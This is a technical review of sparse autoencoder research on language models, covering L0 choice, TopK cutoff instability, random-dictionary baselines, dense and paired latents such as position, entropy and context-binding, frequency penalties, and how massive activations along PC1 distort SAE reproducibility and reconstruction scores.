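If half of a signal's variance is predictable from the other latents, the signal needs twice the variance to justify its own latent. Position in the text is a plausible example of such a signal. Titles and greetings tend to come early, so their latents could each include a small component of the direction for "early".

The extension to always-active signals is our inference. In the toy model, the correlations are between which features fire. If a feature fires on every input, only its strength can vary, so only its strength can be correlated with other features.

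Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but the damage is less widespread. In the larger toy model described earlier, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, while an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Starting too low was also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 came down from 20 learned the right features.

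For a real model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values and measured how strongly the latents' directions overlapped with arbitrary activations. A mixed latent should overlap with more of them. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks at roughly that L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. A larger budget would also help with always-active signals, because the 12 signals from the TopK example take up 19% of the slots when $k=64$ but only 6% when $k=200$.

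There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed features. The researchers suspect the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which sets a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

### Competition at the TopK cutoff

A larger budget has its own drawback under TopK. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, with three random starts per combination. They planted no features, so they sorted the latents by firing rate, classing those that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs as rare and those that fired on at least half of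 inputs as common.

| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, while reconstruction improved as $k$ grew. With a larger $k$, the scores around the cutoff for keeping latents were more often nearly equal, so a small change in wording could reorder the latents there. One latent fell from 128th to 155th after rewording and switched off. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Part of the decline in the table could also come from a change in which latents count as rare, since raising $k$ raises firing rates overall.

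Common latents were much more stable, with sensitivity falling from 99.8% in the smallest SAE to 95.6% in the largest. This is weak evidence that TopK treats always-active signals well, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text before comparing the two versions. A signal such as position has nearly the same average in any two texts of similar length, so its latents would hardly change. The test also can't detect an always-active signal that has no latent.

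Their repair adds a term to the training loss. The term penalizes latents that are active on the original text but, on the reworded text, don't score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Widening the gap at the cutoff for all inputs worked much worse. It quadrupled the reconstruction error and left about a quarter of the latents permanently inactive.

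The repair may partly work by making latents less selective. In one check, the share of active latents that stayed on after rewording rose by 6.5 percentage points, but most of that rise also appeared when the researchers replaced the reworded text with a mismatched one. A latent that fires on everything would satisfy the new term perfectly, so the repair could push dictionaries towards dense latents whether or not the model has dense features. The gain was also much smaller on a Qwen model, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

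### How many planted features an SAE recovers

Most of these toy models are small and have at most as many features as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a harder test with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and an average of 20 active per input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. Every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs in one version, while firing rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3% in the other.

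| Firing rates | SAE design | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| Unequal | TopK | about 71% | 43% |

With equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to find them. On the same data, BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 but still explained two thirds of the variance.

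The unequal version shows that variance explained can be a misleading measure of feature recovery. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs, but its variance explained was no better. By our calculation, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that finds only those can already reproduce much of the activations.

All four designs recovered mainly the most frequent features, though Matryoshka missed some of these and found a few more in the middle of the frequency range. This result may not extend to always-active features, because no planted feature fired on more than about 6% of inputs. The planted features had similar strength when present, so the most frequent ones also contributed most to the variance. An always-active signal can be weak on every token, and the sparsity constraint may then keep it out of the dictionary.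 The planted features also fired independently, so the test did not include the correlations that cause hedging.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Without known features to compare against, researchers judge SAEs on real models with indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could pass those tests without learning its dictionary properly. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they froze the encoder directions, which largely determine when each latent fires. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

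The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify texts by properties such as topic or language, where chance is 0.5. Editing swaps latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
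| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. So a latent with a sensible description and a decent probing score may still have a direction that is mostly random.

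However, the paper's claim that these baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions barely overlap, 0.6 is a strong match. When the limit was tightened to 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, the scores fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. This stricter version is better evidence that the tests are too easy to pass.

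None of these experiments planted an always-active feature, and their tests would be poorly suited to finding one. Probing measures how well a latent separates texts that have some property from texts that don't. A latent that perfectly tracked position would be about equally active in both groups and score close to chance, so a dictionary could lose that latent and keep the same probing score.

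## What frequently firing latents represent in real language models

SAEs for real language models usually contain a few latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents are the obvious place to look for always-active signals, but for some time researchers weren't sure whether they reflected anything in the model or were a side effect of training the SAE.

### The puzzle in 2024

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest latents in several SAEs that they had trained in different ways for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same few latents appeared repeatedly across these SAEs.

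The two densest latents both tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier. Both would apparently have fired more often if TopK had not cut off their weaker values. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a position signal drops out of the top K on tokens near the middle of the text, where it is closest to its average.

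The third densest latent responded to the first token of a text, usually with a value between 14.6 and 14.8. The texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens were first tokens, yet the latent fired on about 30% of all tokens. The other firings were much weaker and followed no clear pattern, and Gao and colleagues suspected that interference caused them. This latent is dense by the usual cut-off, although it detects something rare. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation, but its weaker firings also looked random.

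The ten densest latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs resulted from a failure of optimisation, with one latent cancelling spurious activity in the other.

Some dense latents clearly come from the training settings. An SAE allowed $k$ latents per token could use the same $k$ high-variance directions for every token. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw such solutions begin to appear around $k=256$ and become prominent at $k=512$.

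Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents above the 10% mark in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, an older design that decides separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is. The frequent latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest, though their interpretability improved in sparser SAEs. The researchers listed these latents as a limitation of JumpReLU and expected that changing the training loss could reduce their number.

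### Retraining without the dense subspace

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents. They then set the part of every activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

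After the dense subspace was removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. If SAE training produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have learned them too. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't identify what. The control matched the number of latents removed, not the amount of variance, and the dense subspace probably contains more variance. A signal that varies on every token also need not be a single variable. Suppose 1,000 independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, and each has a small component along the same direction. About ten are active at a time, so the activation along that direction is almost never zero. A latent for that direction would be dense,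 and removing the direction would remove the latent, even though the model has no dense feature there.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, reports that SAEs trained from different random initializations learned much the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. The earlier rotation argument predicts this for Gaussian signals.

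### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measured how common the opposite pairs were. They gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If another latent is exactly opposite in both, the two cosines are $-1$ and the score is 1. A duplicate latent would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found that the high scores came from opposites. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in a TopK SAE for GPT-2 and in SAEs of both types for Gemma.

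*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired latents never fire together. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that one latent in a pair exists to cancel the other, since both would have to fire on the same token. It fits a simpler explanation, in which each latent covers one half of a signal that varies in both directions around its average. The finding doesn't settle what happened in Gao and colleagues' own SAEs.

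An SAE could also represent such a signal with one latent and a lower bias, but that usually increases the sparsity penalty. In the earlier 100-token example, a pair of latents with the bias at the average position has an average total value of 25. A single latent with the bias at the first position averages 49.5, which nearly doubles the L1 penalty. Under an L0 penalty, the pair has an advantage because both latents can stay off for tokens near the average, which is most tokens when the signal is bell-shaped.

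*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also attributes the pairs to the training objective, using an exactly solvable toy model of data along a single line. So the signal can come from the language model even though the SAE splits it in two.

An opposite pair also doesn't show that its line is one of the model's own variables, because an SAE that learned a rotated mixture of position and confidence would form equally good opposite pairs. Dorrell gives another reason to expect distortion. In an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, two latents that are never off at the same time can't keep closely aligned directions, because some small change to the code would lower the loss. If a model had two always-active features with similar directions, such an SAE could not represent them faithfully with one latent each.

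The opposite pairs seem to be specific to SAEs. In a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can each contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers. It had 30 million latents, and the dense ones did not form opposite pairs. One dense latent represented places where a sentence is unlikely to end and another represented places where it might, yet their cosine similarity was only $-0.14$. Chen and Batson saw no reason to expect opposite pairs in a transcoder, because it has to reproduce the effects of a computation rather than activations at both ends of a line, as an SAE does.

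### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues next asked what the dense latents represent. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents per layer. They defined six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance is above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
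| Context-binding | An idea that is current in the particular text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, start with the same character |
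| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance (PC1) | Cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.75 |

A few latents passed more than one test, and the researchers assigned those to the class whose test they trusted most.

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured the residual stream along each latent's decoder direction. It did not use the latent's own value because the researchers suspected that the direction carries position even on tokens where the latent is below its threshold and does not fire. One latent that tracked paragraphs did not respond to line breaks added only for formatting, so it seemed to follow real paragraph boundaries. But latents that correlated with distance from the last full stop also tended to correlate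 with distance from the last line break, because full stops and line breaks often occur together. This made sentence latents hard to distinguish from paragraph latents, and some may be mixtures of the two.

At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test for alphabet latents, but only 21 of them were dense. Those 21 made up 20% of the dense latents at that layer. A latent for the letter R fired on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "br" fired on only 0.6%. These latents seem to differ mainly in how common their letters are. Every token has a position, whereas a next word beginning with R is only fairly common. A good share of the dense latents in the final layer may therefore be ordinary features that happen to pass a 10% cut-off.

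Only a few dense latents reproduce the directions with the most variance. One pair of latents pointing in opposite directions captured most of PC1, while the other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five principal components. Changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size did not remove the principal-component latents or produce many more of them.

The classes appear at different depths. Sentence, paragraph and word-type latents are most common in early layers, context-binding latents appear in the middle, and alphabet and nullspace latents become prominent just before the output. Latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout. The total number of dense latents spikes briefly in layers 0 to 4, is steady from layer 5 to layer 23, and rises in the last two layers. The early spikes are mostly word-type latents just above the 10% cut-off. They disappear when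 the cut-off is 20%, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training.

They also measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers, where 0° means that two subspaces share their directions and 90° means that they are unrelated. Using latents active on more than 20% of tokens, they found one stable subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a marked change in the last few layers. This suggests that the model maintains some dense signals across more than a dozen layers.

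The comparison with ordinary latents is less informative. It used 100 non-dense latents picked at random from each layer, and the angles were close to 90°. But two random samples of 100 from about 16,000 latents would rarely include the same feature, so the angles would be large even if every sparse feature persisted from layer to layer.

### Removing nullspace latents

Most of the six tests measure what a latent correlates with or which tokens it promotes. Sun and colleagues also intervened on two of the classes, starting with the nullspace latents.

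A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect these scores. Researchers call the space they span the nullspace, although their effect is not exactly zero. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder length in the ten weakest directions. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and they made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. Their firing patterns were hard to interpret, and they mostly promoted tokens that were rare in the training data.

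These directions can still affect the output through normalisation. Gemma divides the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding, so adding a large component that the unembedding maps to zero shrinks everything else. If that component is as large as the rest of the vector and perpendicular to it, the rest shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 4, the difference falls to about 2.8. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the probability of the leading one falls from 98% to 94%.

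To test for this effect, Sun and colleagues held the residual stream constant along one latent's direction at a time and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its prediction over more tokens. They tested nullspace latents, which have more than 0.3 of their encoder length in the weak directions, taking one from each opposite pair. They compared these with 50 random latents on 10,000 tokens of web text. Some nullspace latents changed entropy much more than the random ones. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing the signal it shares with its opposite lowered entropy.

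They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value, so that removing the component could no longer enlarge everything else, and most of the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to control its confidence through normalisation, the mechanism earlier researchers had found in "entropy neurons". The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite also followed the model's entropy closely on ordinary text.

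Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the result doesn't extend to the whole class. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track something else, such as attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to when there is nothing useful to copy.

### Steering context-binding pairs

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay on for long stretches of text. When the subject changes, activity often switches from one latent in a pair to the other. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work like a register, a storage slot that marks which idea in a text is current, and that its meaning depends on the text.

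To test this, they gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a text and recorded the phrases on which each latent in a pair had fired. Gemma then continued the text without steering, and again with steering towards each latent in turn. To steer, they removed whatever the residual stream contained along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached in that text. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, or marked it as unclear.

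The main measure was how often a changed judgement went the intended way. This was 81.5% for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% for one at layer 12, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if steering had no consistent effect. The analysis included only pairs with at least 40 changed judgements, and 40 independent coin flips would give 30 or more heads only about once in 1,000 tries. So the directions probably influence what the model writes about.

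A second comparison is evidence that the meaning of these latents depends on the text. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when its example phrases came from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. A latent with a fixed, concrete meaning should have been recognisable in both cases.

But much of this gap could arise without any register. A continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other phrases from that text, and the judge may find nothing in common with phrases about healthcare. The latent could still have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise, such as background information rather than current events. A language model's explanations for the latent that had fired on healthcare or the casino were specific if all the examples came from one text and vague if they came from several.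 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general but uninterpretable feature, and they don't claim to have found a binding mechanism.

Either reading is a problem for the usual way of labelling latents. Researchers normally collect a latent's strongest activations from many texts and look for what they share. For these latents, the examples may have nothing in common, or the similarity may be very hard to see, even though each latent's direction affects what the model writes.

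### How much remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and some of those explanations are weak. A rank correlation of 0.4 with position, for example, accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. They chose the cut-offs mainly to illustrate the classes.

They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, as in the example of 1,000 rare features above, but they have no reliable way to tell which. Even where a set of latents covers the right subspace, individual latents may mix the model's variables, like the rotated pair described earlier. Apart from the work on opposite pairs, nearly all of the analysis concerns one model and one SAE per layer.

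The note by Chen and Batson offers some support from a different model, one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents in their transcoder, many of them related to grammar and formatting, such as latents for content words, line breaks and commas. The content-word latent resembled some that Sun and colleagues had found, but the others had no clear counterpart. Anthropic's researchers had often assumed that such activity was noise. They were surprised to find dense latents among 30 million, because a dictionary that large has room to split them into rarer ones, and they took this as a hint that all ten have some interpretable role. But an earlier calculation showed that training can leave a signal unsplit because splitting it would not lower the loss, so the presence of dense latents is weak evidence that they are interpretable.

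### The dispute over penalising frequent latents

While some researchers were trying to interpret dense latents, others were trying to get rid of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to do this in a set of informal research notes in 2025. They pointed out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate and ignores how unevenly the latents fire. Their remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, a penalty of this kind is

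$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens incurs 1.1 times its ordinary penalty, and one that fires on half of them incurs six times. The researchers kept the ordinary L0 term because the square alone puts too little pressure on very rare latents, and firing rates would then bunch around the average.

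A new penalty largely eliminated frequent latents in JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It left the distribution of the other latents almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated SAEs. The JumpReLU paper had raised the possibility that removing frequent latents would reduce the performance of JumpReLU SAEs to that of Gated SAEs, but this did not happen in this test.

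The effect on interpretability depended on how Smith and colleagues averaged the scores. A simple average over latents showed no clear pattern. They preferred to weight each latent by how often it fires, because otherwise an SAE could score well with thousands of simple latents for word pairs while relying mostly on a few uninterpretable dense latents. On the weighted score, the new SAEs generally did better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs did best at low L0. At high L0, SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable while the other types became less so, which the researchers couldn't explain.

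A commenter objected that frequent latents might be directions within a dense subspace, or parts of a common multidimensional feature. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable individually. Splitting them into latents that fire less often could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a less accurate account of what the model represents. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, because the ordinary sparsity loss at least relates to describing activations as briefly as possible, but nothing comparable explains why the spread of firing rates should matter.

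In the position example, splitting lowers the penalty. When $p_0 = 0.1$, two latents that each fire on half the tokens have a total penalty of $6\lambda$, while fifty latents that each cover 2% of positions, much like those in the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier, have a total of $1.2\lambda$. Under the ordinary L0 penalty, both totals are $\lambda$. A signal that lies exactly along one line is harder to divide by position, because a latent with a single threshold can't fire only on a middle range. Training could still attach parts of the signal to content latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

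The 2024 results may also show splitting. Gated SAEs had fewer latents above 10% than JumpReLU SAEs, but about as many above 1%, and considerably more when reconstruction was good. We would expect this pattern if Gated SAEs had split dense signals into moderately frequent latents, though it could have other causes.

Smith and colleagues had raised the same concern in their notes, as the commenter later acknowledged. In their reply, they agreed that this kind of pathology was plausible and said they were sharing an idea others might find useful, not a method they believed to be better. They defended ad hoc training methods, which have often worked well in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter accepted that principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet the condition. Smith and colleagues also wrote in their notes that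 they had not tested the new SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing.

Rajamanoharan helped develop the penalty and also co-wrote the later paper in which Sun and colleagues say their findings challenge attempts to remove dense latents this way. The retraining experiment partly supports that criticism. If the dense signal is in the activations, a penalty on the SAE can only change where the signal ends up, not remove it. A frequency penalty might still help with latents like GPT-2's first-token latent, which fires mostly on what looks like interference. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could measure how well an SAE trained with the penalty still reconstructs the dense subspace, and how many latents it needs to do so.

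## One dominant direction: how massive activations distort dictionaries and their scores

One class of dense latent in Gemma 2 2B tracked PC1, the direction of greatest variance. In several other language models, PC1 accounts for nearly all the variance. In those models, an SAE can score almost perfectly by reproducing that one direction, and the latents that reproduce it can look like the most important ones in the dictionary.

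### Massive activations and attention sinks

Attention sinks arise because a head's attention weights at each token must sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Models tend to put the spare attention on a few tokens, often the first in the text. Early MLP layers mark these tokens with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values are mostly the same whatever the text is about.

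Massive activations can dominate the variance even though few tokens have them. If a signal has size $A$ on a share $q$ of tokens and is zero on the rest, its variance is $q(1-q)A^2$. A signal of size 100 on 1% of tokens has a variance of 99. If everything else in the activation has a total variance of 3, that signal accounts for 97% of the total.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1 in the middle layers of ten models and found that it accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They also measured it again after dropping the first token of each text:

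| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token. In Llama, this token is a special marker the software adds to the start of every text. Without the marker, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after the first ordinary token was removed, so the location of massive activations depends partly on how the text is presented. In Qwen, massive activations also occur elsewhere in the text, but only 1.9% of tokens had very large activations. PC1's share of the variance is therefore a poor measure of how many tokens carry the signal.

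The mechanism may still be always active, because every later token can attend to the sink. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of one early MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction had no effect. First tokens make up only about 1% of the text, so a rise this large must come mostly from later tokens. Restoring the component at the middle layer barely lowered the loss, which suggests that the layers in between had already used it.

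In another test, they replaced the PC1 component at the middle layer with its average for that position in the text. This hardly changed the loss in GPT-2 or Llama, so the later layers in these models rely on PC1 for something close to a fixed value in a fixed place. In Qwen the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.4, as we would expect if some sinks appear at different positions in different texts.

### The most important latents are the least reproducible

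SAE training starts from random weights, and different starts can lead to different dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other run. Only 42% of latents were shared for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

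We might expect the latents that affect the model's predictions most to be the most reproducible across runs, because the data should determine their directions most firmly. Delisle and Tan tested this with TopK SAEs that had $k=64$ and four latents per dimension of the residual stream. They zeroed one latent at a time in the SAE's reconstruction, ran the model on the result, and ranked the latents by how much the prediction loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in another run.

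In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 for 50 latents picked at random. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models showed the same pattern, with matches for only 4% to 13% of the top 50. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is least dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had matches. The problem is limited to the very top of the ranking, where researchers often choose latents to study. Over whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation.

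### How several latents tile PC1

Delisle and Tan attribute the reversal to what they call tiling. An SAE can represent PC1 equally well with latents that point straight along it or with latents that are only partly aligned with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "tiling" for a different phenomenon, in which latents each cover part of a curved set of activations.

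Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Take two latents with directions

$$d_+ = v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta, \qquad d_- = v\cos\theta - u\sin\theta .$$

The two latents reproduce a PC1 component of size $a$ when both have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because their parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. If the alignment $\cos^2\theta$, the squared cosine similarity between a latent and PC1, is 0.1, each latent contributes $0.5a$ along PC1 and $1.5a$ along $u$, with opposite signs along $u$.

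Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves an error of $0.5a$ along PC1 and an uncancelled $1.5a$ along $u$, for a total squared error of $2.5a^2$. Setting both to zero leaves a squared error of only $a^2$. So a latent can look crucial when removed alone even though removing the pair would cause less error.

The construction also explains why runs disagree. It works for any $u$, and TopK does not favor any particular choice. If a second run uses a direction perpendicular to the first run's $u$, the cosine similarity between a latent from one run and a latent from the other is at most 0.1, far below the threshold for a match. Unlike the directions in the earlier case of two Gaussian signals, PC1 is determined by the data, but training can build it in many ways.

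Trained SAEs fit this account well. Each had 38 to 106 latents with intermediate alignment with PC1, about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of these tiles recurred in another run. The few latents that pointed almost straight along PC1 recurred every time. Gemma 2 2B had two of these, much like the opposite pair in its public SAE. Delisle and Tan then removed only the part of each top-50 latent perpendicular to PC1, so the SAE still reconstructed PC1 as before. This reproduced 98% of the total damage in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen, but only 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, so broken cancellation explains less of the damage there.

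Part of the reversal depends on setting latents to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active latent's value with another of its own positive values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared without any change to the SAE. We suspect this is because GPT-2's first-token signal hardly varies between texts, so the replacement value is close to the original and most of the cancellation remains. Sharing was still only 52% in Qwen and 28% in Pythia-1.4B.

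### What the score leaves out

PC1 distorts reconstruction scores too. FVU is squared error divided by total variance, and both can be split into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Let $E_1$ and $E_\perp$ be the two parts of the average squared error, and $V_1$ and $V_\perp$ the two parts of the variance. PC1's share of the variance is $w_1 = V_1/(V_1+V_\perp)$, so

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E_1+E_\perp}{V_1+V_\perp} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp}.$$

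The last fraction is the FVU for everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.97, so the content error is about 33 times the reported error. The reported FVU of 0.0044 therefore implies a content error of about 0.15. The measured value was 0.14, because PC1's share was slightly lower on the test text. The SAE explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed about a seventh of the variance outside PC1. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Qwen, a dictionary that reproduced only PC1 would still explain 99.9% of the total variance.

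The effect on published SAEs depends mostly on how their designers prepared the activations. Content FVU was typically about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, but only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The OpenAI SAEs rescale every token's activation to the same length, which shrinks massive activations. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

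Qwen-Scope removed extremely large activations before training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of tokens in a similar way at the early and middle layers, the ratio was about 1.03. With those tokens included, it was 92 or more, and at one layer the SAEs had a larger total error than a baseline that always predicts the average activation. A good score on the remaining tokens doesn't measure how the dictionary handles attention sinks, because it wasn't trained on them.

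### Adding an L1 penalty

Delisle and Tan's first remedy adds a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss. To reconstruct a PC1 component of size $a$ exactly, the latent values must sum to at least $a$, and only latents that point straight along PC1 reach that minimum. The values of the two tiles above sum to $a/\cos\theta$, or about $3.2a$ at an alignment of 0.1, so the penalty favours latents that point along PC1.

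On GPT-2, the penalty at a weight of 0.3 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs from 6% to 95%, while changing L0 and content FVU by less than 1%. But it did not produce a dedicated latent for PC1. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of all partly aligned latents now recurred in other runs.

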